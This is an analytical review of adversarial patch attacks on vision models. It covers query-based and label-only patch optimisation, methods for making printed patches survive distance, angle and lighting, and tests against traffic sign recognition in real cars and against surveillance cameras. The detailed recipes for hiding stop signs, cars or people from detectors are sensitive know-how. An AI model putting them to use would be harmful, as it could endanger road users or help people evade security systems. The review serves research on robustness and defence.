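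An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate, but how much each answer reveals matters. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the network's confidence values, from decision-based attacks, which use only the top label. If a small change to the patch lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.90 to 0.85, a score-based attacker knows that the change helped, while a decision-based attacker sees "cat" both times and can't tell.

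An attacker who can see the target's scores can estimate a gradient from random changes to the patch, as Han and colleagues did with a robot's movements. Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024) used this kind of estimate in *BB-Patch* to make a universal patch for image classifiers, which lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.02% to 34.21%. They don't say how many queries this took, so the result doesn't show whether the attack is practical.

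The pattern also may not have caused the drop. The patch made on ResNet-50 left VGG16 with an accuracy of 34.22% and MobileNet with 34.21%, practically the same as ResNet-50. Kumar and colleagues infer from this that the patch is independent of the architecture. But a large square that hides the main object would also lower the accuracy of all three networks by similar amounts, and they didn't test a random patch. Even if hiding the object explains the drop, scores that agree to within 0.01 points are strange for networks whose clean accuracies differ by four points, and the reported numbers may contain an error.

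MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, describe a score-based attack on detectors, PatchBandit, that makes a separate patch for each image. It works in rounds:

1. Choose a place for the patch from a grid. A simple statistical model predicts how promising each place is from its distance to objects, its texture and whether it touches the border, and learns from the results of earlier rounds.
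2. Try a set of random variations of the patch there, and record how much each lowers the detector's confidence in the class it was originally most sure of.
3. Change the patch in the direction that the better variations suggest.
4. If several rounds bring no progress, enlarge the patch.

The attack counts as a success if it lowers the confidence by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. A fall from 0.91 to 0.30 would not qualify because the final confidence is still above 0.10.

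| Detector | Success (%) | Median patch area (% of image) | Median "queries", main table | Median "queries", second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5 | 8.32 | 1,079 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7 | 0.92 | 177 | 8 |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1 | 8.32 | 290 | 290 |

The paper gives two very different query counts for the same attack on each of the first two detectors, 49 and 1,079 for one and 8 and 177 for the other. The smaller numbers are probably rounds, because 22 queries per round plus one for the clean image would give the larger numbers (49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 and 8 × 22 + 1 = 177). The 290 for YOLOS does not fit this pattern as a query count, so it is probably also a number of rounds, which would mean about 6,400 queries. For their main claim about efficiency, MohajerAnsari and colleagues compare 49 queries with the 110,000 of an earlier attack and claim a saving of more than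 three orders of magnitude. With 1,079 queries, the saving is about a hundredfold, and the earlier attack made a universal patch, which is harder.

The method as described chooses where to put the patch using the objects' true bounding boxes, which a black-box attacker wouldn't have. But it doesn't need them, since a version without the statistical model did equally well, with success rates of 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3%. A more serious gap is that MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no test with a plain or random patch. The search can put the patch on top of the object, where an ordinary square might also hide it, so the success rates are an upper estimate of the computed pattern's effect. The most convincing results are the very small patches that worked on Faster R-CNN, because a square covering 0.92% of the image can hide only a small object.

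Attacks on classifiers seem to need a similar number of queries when the patch only has to work on one image. *STROKE* (2026), which uses irregularly shaped patches that nominally cover 1% or 2% of the image, reports high success against a ResNet-50 within a few thousand queries.

### Trial and error with labels alone

When the target returns only a label, an attacker sees no effect from most small changes. DevoPatch, an attack by Chen and colleagues, gets around this by copying pixels instead of computing them. It starts from a picture that the target already assigns to the wanted class, cuts out a rectangle, and pastes it at the same place in the victim's picture. Four whole numbers, the coordinates of two corners, define the rectangle, and an evolutionary search looks for the smallest one that still produces the wanted label. The result is a fragment of a photograph that works for one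 picture, so it is more like covering one object with part of another than like the 2017 patch.

Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, tried to compute a patch that would make a model label any picture of one class as another class. The model returns only a label for each picture, but testing a patch on 100 pictures gives a graded measure of how well it works. If the number of pictures with the wanted label rises from 12 to 15, the patch has improved.

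The HardBeat attack first tries random positions and patterns, mostly with extreme pixel values, and keeps the best position. For each picture, it then uses random variations of the patch to estimate a direction in which to change it. Each variation scores +1 if it produces the label the attacker wants and −1 if not, and the attack subtracts the average score from each to get its weight. If only the first of four variations works, the average is −0.5 and the weights are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The patch therefore moves towards the first variation and away from the others.

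Directions from different pictures can cancel each other out, so HardBeat gives more weight to pictures on which the latest changes have helped, and less to those that already get the label the attacker wants. For one pair of classes, cat and dog, this raised the success rate from 20.9% to 80.1%. To avoid getting stuck, the search sometimes returns to one of its best earlier patches or to a mixture of two good ones.

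Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per patch, enough to test only 500 patches on all 100 pictures. Each patch covered 7 × 7 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, or 4.79% of the area. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the success rate was above 90% for 7 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, above 50% for 25, and 10% or lower for 30. The best adapted label-only alternative had no pair above 90% and 7 above 50%. Having the weights would not have prevented all the failures, since a white-box attack also had limited success on the hardest pairs.

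Tao and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, using only 10 pictures and 240 queries per patch. Average success was 74% on both. However, they had trained both classifiers themselves, on photographs of house numbers, and nobody else used them. Each average also covers only ten pairs of classes, and the two services were not tested on the same ten. On a local ResNet-18 for the same photographs, success exceeded 70% for only 14 of 90 pairs, even with 50,000 queries. The pairs tested on the services were therefore probably easier than most, or the hosted classifiers were weaker, so 240 queries is not a reliable estimate of what a patch usually needs.

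### Which route suits which attacker

Transferring a patch made on a surrogate model is the only option when the target gives no feedback, as with a camera on someone else's building. It suits an attacker who wants to hide people or vehicles and doesn't mind which wrong answer the detector gives. An attacker who needs a particular wrong class from an unknown classifier should expect to fail about four times in five, even with a large patch, a modern surrogate and pictures of that class.

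The attacker has no way to test the patch on the target beforehand, so they may not discover that it fails to transfer from the surrogate model until the attack. The best available guide is how similar the target is to the surrogate. *IAP* (2025), which presents a method for making patches hard to see, found that transfer between classifiers depended on their relative sizes and how similar their architectures were.

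Querying the target suits an attacker who can use a public interface, or who owns a copy of the product and can read its output. The number of queries depends on how general the patch must be, because the attacker has to try each candidate on every training picture. About a thousand may be enough for a single image if the model returns scores, whereas HardBeat used up to 50,000 for one pair of classes. A physical patch needs even more variety, since it has to work at different distances and angles. Chen and colleagues note that each query may cost money, and that a long series of similar images can look like fraud to the operator.

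A query also reveals the task, so an attacker who starts out knowing neither the weights nor the task learns the task from the first few answers. A list of boxes, for example, shows that the target is a detector, and the class names in it show part of what the target can output. Transfer doesn't reveal the task, so the attacker has to know something about it beforehand. For the optimal-transport patch, the attacker needs a class from the target's list, and for AdvAD and TriPatch, the attacker needs to know that the target is a detector. Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) state the same condition explicitly in *TnT Attacks!*, which presents patches that look like flowers. Their black-box attacker has a patch made on another network for the same classification task.

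An attacker can also combine the two routes, either by using queries to label images and train a surrogate that imitates the target, or by making a patch on an existing surrogate and refining it with queries to the target. The black-box version of *IAP* takes the second approach, running 400 steps on a ResNet-50 and then 200 query-based steps. It needs at most 12,000 queries per image and reports high untargeted success on several classifiers. An attacker with a limited number of queries is probably better off starting from a surrogate's patch than from random pixels, provided the surrogate is similar enough to the target for the patch to be a useful start.

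## Does a patch still work once it is printed and placed in a scene?

A printed patch can work, but from fewer positions than digital tests suggest. In *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), printed patches made a classifier output the chosen class in 45% of photographs, while pasting the same patches into images with software predicted 52%. The gap was much larger from close up and at a steep angle, where the software predicted 60% and the printed patches almost never worked.

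An attacker who edits an image file knows which numbers the network will receive. One who prints a patch has to predict them.

### From the file to the network

Printing changes a patch's colours before it is placed in a scene. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median colour shift was 14.4 on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1, and the colours were on average 46% less vivid. Printing and scanning alone reduced the targeted success of the optimal-transport patches by about a third.

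The camera receives the light that the ink reflects, so the same print looks different in sun, in shade and under a coloured lamp. Glossy paper also adds its own reflections.

Distance then removes fine detail. An object of width W at distance d appears f × W / d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues designed a pattern of 256 × 256 cells for a decal 2 m wide on a vehicle's roof. In an aerial image where each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide, so each pixel averages roughly 7 × 7 cells. Viewing the patch from the side also narrows it, to half its width at 60 degrees from head-on.

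Motion blurs the pattern along the direction of travel. A camera moving sideways at 5 m/s with a 1/100-second exposure smears the scene by 5 cm.

The camera's sensor adds random noise, and its image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw signal into a picture through a series of non-linear steps. According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), earlier physical attacks assumed that the optics, sensor and ISP preserve the pattern. That study exploited small differences in processing to target individual camera types, so an attacker may also need to know the camera model. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes one response, the Camera-Agnostic Patch, which is optimised using a simulated ISP.

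Finally, software resizes the picture to the network's input size, which averages neighbouring pixels once more.

### Three corrections

Attackers usually use EOT's random transformations and two penalties on the pattern to prepare a patch for printing and placement in a scene. Both penalties come from a 2016 attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues, who printed patterns on eyeglass frames.

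The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. A common version is

NPS(p) = Σ_i min over c of ‖p_i − c‖

where p_i is the colour of pixel i and c runs over a list of printable colours. A pixel that matches a colour on the list adds nothing. If a pixel is pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), it adds √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.37.

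Total variation (TV) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ_i,j √( (p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)² )

The total variation (TV) of a single row of pixels is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a TV of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a TV of 1. If the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels averages two of these, the row with the lower TV becomes 0, 1 and keeps its pattern, while the other becomes 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey.

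The attacker adds both penalties to the attack loss, each with a weight. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the TV weight for patches meant to hide cars from an aerial YOLOv3 detector. With no TV penalty, strips placed around a car lowered the detector's objectness score by 33% on average. The reduction was 81% with a weight of 1 and 47% with a weight of 40, which left the strips almost uniform in colour. The benefit probably comes from resizing, because the software shrinks each strip of 400 × 25 pixels to fit a small car in a 256 × 256 image. Better printing can't explain it, because the test was digital.

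The evidence for NPS is weaker. Yuan and Zhang tried four weights, including zero, and found little difference in where the patch worked. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports that removing NPS made the person-hiding patch of Thys and colleagues less effective, raising the detector's average precision from 25% to 45%. But that test was digital too, so printability should not have mattered, and it compared only one patch of each kind, so the gap may be due to chance differences between runs.

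One weakness of NPS is that attackers usually compute it from a generic list of colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead restricted the patch to colours they had measured on their own printer, and compared it with a patch restricted to an evenly spaced set of digital colours, keeping the other 17 recorded settings identical. In simulation, the printable patch was stronger against three of six ordinary segmentation networks. Averaged over three runs, its success against DeepLabv3 was 77.5%, compared with 65.5% for the other patch. It was weaker against CLIPSeg, which finds whatever a text prompt names, at 43% compared with 55%.

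Tests with eleven more palettes contradicted the initial suspicion that duller colours helped by keeping the optimiser away from detail that the camera would lose. Three random palettes with the same number of colours, and nearly the same lightness and vividness, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The particular hues seem to matter, though nobody has explained why.

Realism requirements other than colour also make a patch less effective. When Shrestha and colleagues added requirements for coarse detail, smooth areas and a resemblance to an ordinary printed design, the success rate of a 1.2 m patch fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

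### Distance, angle and light

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 printed patches meant to hide people, using 540 frames from a phone camera. The detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. (The paper gives this range but lists the tested distances as 3, 6 and 9 m.) People are normally harder to detect from further away, so the rise suggests that the patches became less effective with distance. With defences running, precision was 30% to 50% lower within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles.

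The patches also did less harm in brighter light. Bright light might wash out the print or just make people easier to see, and the test doesn't show which. The 540 frames include only 18 per patch on average, too few to cover every combination of five light levels, three distances and a range of angles.

Results from real cars partly agree. Woo and Lee report how much of the detector's confidence remained when a car had a patch on its roof, and they credit the figures to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. For one car, 20% remained in shade and 29% in sun. For another, light made no difference, but 34% remained when the car was moving, compared with about 25% when it was parked.

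Yuan and Zhang tested where a fixed patch stops working. They photographed seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and reconstructed each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They made a patch for one view, attached it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, and rendered it from other positions. They also printed the patch, stuck it on the real object and took about 305 photographs per scene.

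The table compares the printed patch with the reconstruction and with the usual digital method, which warps a flat patch and pastes it into the picture. The figures are targeted success rates, in percent, on the classifier used to make the patches.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Printed patch | Flat patch pasted in | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
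| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All photographs | | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Yuan and Zhang describe the reconstruction as 99.3% consistent with the photographs, but this figure compares only the overall averages, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Row by row, the reconstruction is off by about 6 percentage points on average and the pasted patch by about 19, though beyond 3 m the pasted patch matches the photographs more closely. The high success at steep angles between 1 and 3 m is odd, and may mean that different objects dominate different rows.

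They then rendered 59 objects and 28 street scenes from 2,457 viewpoints each. Success was highest near the view they had made the patch for, and usually fell as the camera moved away or to the side. Rolling the camera mattered little, since it doesn't change the patch's size or shape. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at bad distances and angles.

In the same renderings, patches made without EOT worked almost only near the original view. Training with changes of perspective, size and position gave most of EOT's benefit, while training only with blur, noise and compression gave almost none. The renderings didn't include changes in lighting, weather or motion blur, so training for those may still help on a real street.

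### Patterns made to survive resizing

TV smooths a pattern everywhere, including edges that the attack may need. The paper on optimised clusters instead builds the patch from small areas of a single colour with sharp borders. It groups nearby pixels of similar colour using an algorithm called SLIC, then gives each group its average colour.

The method repeats the clustering at every optimisation step, so the groups can change shape as the patch develops. To pass the gradient back through the clustering, it treats the groups as fixed for that step and averages the gradient within each one. If four pixels in a group have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6, each receives 3.

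In a digital test on YOLOv2, two clustered patches reduced average precision from 100% to 22% and 16%, compared with 25% for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 92% for random noise. Clustering a finished patch gave 31%, so the clustering has to happen during optimisation. The paper doesn't explain how the two patches were chosen from the many settings tried, and part of their advantage may come from selecting good runs.

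For the physical test, they showed each patch on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 m and from different angles. The screen kept the position and lighting the same for every patch, and let them use a black screen and random noise as controls. The clustered patches did better than the older one in most positions. However, results varied unpredictably from one distance to the next, and in separate trials with real people, patches failed under most changes of position and rotation. Because the screen test involved no printing, it also did not measure the effect of colours lost in print.

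### What the attacker has to guess

With EOT, the attacker has to choose a range of sizes and angles before seeing how the camera will approach. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when the attacker chooses the wrong range. They made patches for 100 target classes on a ResNet-50 and tested each on 512 images.

Patch size mattered most, and success dropped sharply when the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image's width, or 9% of its area. If a camera's image width equals its focal length in pixels, a 40 cm sheet fills 30% of the width only within about 1.3 m. At 9 m it fills about 4%, or 10 pixels once the image is resized to 224 pixels wide. Patches made at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches made at small sizes did when enlarged, perhaps because the large ones relied less on individual pixels.

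Patches trained over a wider range of rotations had higher average success but a lower peak, so an attacker who knows the angle can do better by training for that angle alone. Position within the image mattered little for these classifier patches if they had been trained at random positions.

Position relative to an object can matter much more, and the position that works best digitally may not work best in a real scene. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around a car lowered the objectness score by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on its roof. In physical tests, roof patches left 20% to 34% of the detector's confidence in the street scene, but strips left 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on exact alignment with the car, while a roof patch moves with it. This explanation is plausible but rests on only two physical measurements with strips.

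### One patch with several effects

Changing conditions normally make an attack harder, but *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses them to control what the patch does. Its patch on a stop sign is meant to do nothing in ordinary light, hide the sign from a detector under one colour of light, and make the detector report a traffic light under another.

This is possible because coloured light changes the contrast between inks. Suppose one ink reflects half of the red and half of the green light, and another reflects half of the red and half of the blue. Under red light they look the same. Under green light the first looks bright and the second looks black, so a different pattern appears.

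Jiang and colleagues find such a patch by minimising the sum of one loss for normal behaviour and a separate loss for each condition. Each additional effect leaves fewer patterns that satisfy all the requirements. The table gives success rates in percent for each effect and for all the required behaviours together.

| Detector | Hiding, digital | Hiding, real sign | Wrong label, digital | Wrong label, real sign | All together, digital | All together, real sign |
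|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 91.8 | 60.2 | 85.9 | 45.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 91.2 | 96.7 | 75.4 | 58.8 | 71.9 | 48.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.6 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 69.2 | 80.3 | 36.7 |

Hiding the sign worked as well in the real scene as on the computer, but producing a chosen wrong label became 16 to 32 points less reliable. The main results don't include a test of the same coloured light on an ordinary stop sign, so the light itself may account for some of the hiding.

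A second version uses a nearby traffic cone as the switch. The patch hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 95.5% of frames when the cone was within 5 cm of the sign, but in only 51.5% when it was 15 to 20 cm away. Success also fell as the camera moved back, from 95% at 2 to 4 m to 51% at 8 to 10 m. The attacker has to control the light or the cone as well as the patch. Daylight weakens the light-activated version because it washes out the projected colour.

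### Separating the pattern from the object

As in digital tests, a printed patch needs a control: an ordinary sheet of the same size and material, in the same position and seen from the same views. Shrestha and colleagues subtract its success rate from that of the patch:

net success = success with the patch − success with the control

Yuan and Zhang's "attack gain" subtracts only the failures that occur with no patch, so it still includes any effect of covering 20% of the object. This matters less for their targeted results, because a blank sheet would rarely produce them.

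Woo and Lee tested random patches and concluded that the computed patterns caused most of the damage. Their mAP figures support this for only one of three arrangements.

| Position | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch | Share of the drop that a random patch also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 72% |
| Strips on three sides | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 59% |
| Strips on two sides | 56.2 | 39.7 | 10.9 | 37% |

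The reduction in objectness supports their conclusion better, since the random roof patch lowered the score by 29% and the computed one by 73%.

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the control. In simulation, the printable patch of Shrestha and colleagues succeeded 12.7% of the time against the segmentation network SegFormer-B0. Their control, the ordinary printed design from which the patch started, succeeded 0.1% of the time, which suggests that optimisation added 12.6 points. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time, which reduces the difference to 4.5 points. A tester should try several ordinary patterns and compare the patch with the most harmful one.

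A physical test also needs enough photographs. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals at a small scale, put them on model vehicles and recorded no successful attacks. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, the true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Their upper bound of 13.3% corresponds to 21 trials, too few to rule out the 12.1% success rate they had found in simulation. Three more failures would have brought the bound below 12.1%.

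## Do patches work against products in use?

Published patches have fooled products in use, but not often. In the largest test on cars, two of 30 combinations of patch, sign and car worked. In a widely reported test on a surveillance camera, a patterned car escaped detection only after the testers also covered its windows.

A product processes many frames, may combine each with earlier frames or data from other sensors, and then decides whether to show a sign, save a photograph or raise an alert. A patch can fool the network in most frames without changing that decision. Brown and colleagues' 2017 trial on a phone app avoided this difficulty because the app classified whatever the camera was pointed at.

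### Four cars, thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested stickers meant to hide road signs from traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance feature that reads signs through a windscreen camera and shows them to the driver. They used four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. An agreement with the manufacturers prevents them from saying which four, so they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which gives five pairs of car and sign type.

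The researchers chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred to unknown networks in physical tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so they rebuilt all three after consulting the attacks' creators. They made each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six attacks and, with five pairs of car and sign, 30 combinations.

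The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph from about 50 m away. The attack succeeded if the car failed to show a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit sign on passing it. The cars showed every unaltered sign. They can't have been using map data, because the signs stood on the roof only for the test.

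| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper (%) | C2, stop sign | The other four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 3 of 3 runs (made on Faster R-CNN), 0 of 3 (made on YOLOv5) | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 0 of 3 runs (made on Faster R-CNN), 3 of 3 (made on YOLOv5) | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the best transfer rate of the three and had already fooled one commercial car of an undisclosed model, but it failed in all 30 runs here.

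C2 still recognised the stop sign under four of the six attacks, including RP2 and SIB when made on the other surrogate. The two successes therefore probably come from the computed patterns rather than from covering part of the sign, though Wang and colleagues didn't test plain stickers.

Three runs per combination are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By an exact binomial bound, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate the uncertainty for a single combination because its three runs always agreed, but this bound doesn't require the results to vary. The totals are much more informative, since an attack that worked nine times in ten would almost never fail 30 times in a row.

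Their claim to cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 is overstated, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. Leaving out the untested brand lowers the figure to between 19% and 30%, and even this assumes that all of a brand's cars behave like the one tested.

### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating why the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. C1 no longer did by the 20-second test.

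Ordinary object tracking also carries a detection from one frame to the next, but typically for no more than three seconds. These cars remembered the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Remembering signs this way makes sense for the driver, because a speed limit takes effect at the sign and a stop sign matters until the car reaches it.

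Hiding a sign from a car is harder if the car stores the signs it has recognised. If the camera recognises the sign at any point on the approach, fooling the network for the rest of the way achieves nothing. The same memory makes it easier to fool the car with a fake sign, because the car has to recognise it only once.

Suppose a vehicle approaching a sign has five chances to recognise and store it, and an attack has an independent 80% chance of succeeding each time. A hiding attack has to succeed all five times, so its probability of success is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A fake sign has to succeed only once, so its probability is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%.

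A camera that takes 20 frames a second records 60 frames in a three-second approach. If detecting the sign in one frame is enough to store it, a patch that hides the sign in 99% of frames has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of hiding it for the whole approach.

### Measuring a whole approach

Most earlier studies reported the average success rate over frames or distances. To estimate what a car with memory would do, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n distance ranges and measure the success rate in each. They write h_i for the share of frames in range i in which the patch hides the sign, and a_i for the share in which a fake sign appears. (The symbols are simplified here.) Their system-level measures are

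SysHA = Π_i h_i^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − a_i)^(m/n)

where Π means the product over all ranges and m is the number of chances the car has to store the sign. If the camera first recognises a normal sign at distance d, the car moves at speed v, and storing a sign takes time t, then m = d / (v × t).

For example, a car that can read a sign from 30 m, drives at 10 m/s and needs one second to store a sign has three chances to store it. If a patch hides the sign in 90%, 80% and 50% of frames in three equal distance ranges, the average is 73%, but SysHA is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% because the patch must work every time. With the same rates, a fake sign succeeds 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 99% of the time, since the car only has to store it once. A car that needs only half a second has six chances to store the real sign, and SysHA drops to 0.36², or 13%.

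Hiding has to succeed at every chance the car gets, while faking has to succeed only once. If the rates for hiding and faking are equal and the car has at least one chance, SysAA therefore can't be lower than SysHA. The gap is largest when both rates are 50%. With two chances, hiding then succeeds 25% of the time and faking 75%, a gap of 50 points. With five, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%, a gap of 93.8 points. The paper describes these gaps as minimums, but they are the maximums for two and five chances. At a rate of 90% and five chances, the gap is 41 points.

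Wang and colleagues then printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs and tested them outdoors against networks whose output they could read. They calculated SysHA for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second, and averaged the results. The table gives success rates in percent. The unknown networks are six detectors not used to make the patches.

| Attack | Known network, average over distances | Known network, SysHA | Unknown networks, average over distances | Unknown networks, SysHA |
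|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

The distance at which an attack works worst limits the attacker most. Against the network it was made on, RP2 hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. FTE succeeded 89% of the time within 5 m but only 3% of the time between 15 and 20 m.

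The exact values depend heavily on the storage time, and the experiments showed only that this is one second or less. At 30 mph, RP2's measured rates give a SysHA of 15% if storing a sign takes one second and 2% if it takes half a second.

The new measures can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB includes a version that makes a fake stop sign appear. When the attacker had full access to the network, this version's success rate per frame was about a third of the hiding version's, but its SysAA was 87.6%, compared with a SysHA of 45.1% for the hiding version. On unknown networks, the fake-sign version reached 64.2% and the hiding version 12.4%.

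Fake signs gained little from nesting a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. The refinement looked valuable because it raised RP2's average success rate by 22 points, but it raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

These figures for fake signs are calculated, not measured, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. They list one earlier study that tried fake signs on a commercial car, in which Sato and colleagues (2024) examined pictures from text-to-image generators on a single Tesla model. Fake signs may plausibly work more often than hiding attacks on real cars, but this needs to be tested on several car models.

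A patch that makes a car misread one sign as another is harder to assess, because the result depends on what the car does when two readings conflict. If the car keeps its first reading, the patch has to work at the greatest distance at which the car reads the sign. If a later reading replaces the first, a patch that produces a false speed limit has to work at the shortest distance.

### Does memory explain the failures?

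Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason why so few attacks worked on the cars. Their own results give only partial support. C1 did not keep signs in memory, but all six attacks failed on it. C2 did, and it was the only car that any attack fooled. (The scoring was equally strict for C1, since showing the stop sign at any time before reaching it counted as a failed attack.)

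The formulas also treat the outcomes at different moments of an approach as independent. They probably aren't, because a patch that the camera misreads at one moment will probably look much the same a moment later. If a patch either works throughout an approach or fails throughout it, then one that works 80% of the time at any single moment also works in 80% of whole approaches, and SysHA makes hiding look harder than it is.

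In the road tests, none of the 30 combinations of patch and car had mixed results. About ten should have if each run had succeeded with a probability of 12.6%, the average SysHA on unknown networks. Success therefore seems to have depended on the combination, and hardly at all on luck during the approach. This suggests that the main obstacle was the unfamiliar network, as in other transfer attacks, and that memory added to the difficulty.

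The slow speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the cars had about six times as long to recognise the sign as they would on many roads. Nobody has repeated these tests at road speed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Patterns for clothing and for a Toyota

Someone hiding from surveillance cameras faces a similar problem, because one confident detection may be enough to save a picture or raise an alert. At the Def Con conference in August 2026, security professional Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, which makes patterns for clothing and cars. By early September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for its garments (rawveg, 2026, *The Camouflage Hoodie*).

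TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) recounts that Swearingen reported about 31 million tests and said he had patterns that could defeat all 11 detection algorithms he had tried. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes the tests as digital. It also quotes Swearingen as saying that beating a single model is a solved problem for him, but that he is still looking for one pattern that works across many. His claim about the 11 algorithms is therefore best read as meaning that he could defeat each one with some pattern, not that a single pattern defeated them all.

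*DarkCogswell* (2026), hamradio.my's summary of the project's research, lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. In simulation, garments covering the whole body hid people from that detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). The project compares its patterns with a solid black garment of the same shape, which is a good control, but the summary doesn't give the black garment's result in this test.

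Even in a computer simulation, the detector found the person in 38% of cases. If a camera had five independent chances to detect someone walking past, a patch with a 61.7% success rate would have a 9% chance of hiding them every time. As with the cars, the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure could be higher, but folds in the cloth, distance and lighting would lower it. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) also notes large gaps between simulation and real-world use.

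Evading a person detector also differs from evading face recognition, a distinction Swearingen discusses in Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. A person detector locates human bodies, while face recognition compares a face with stored ones. A hoodie that keeps a detector from marking the body doesn't necessarily stop face recognition from identifying the wearer's uncovered face.

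In the test on a commercial camera, Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose plate readers are used in thousands of American communities. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said in August. According to the headline of Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), Flock's cameras couldn't recognize the Yaris as a car.

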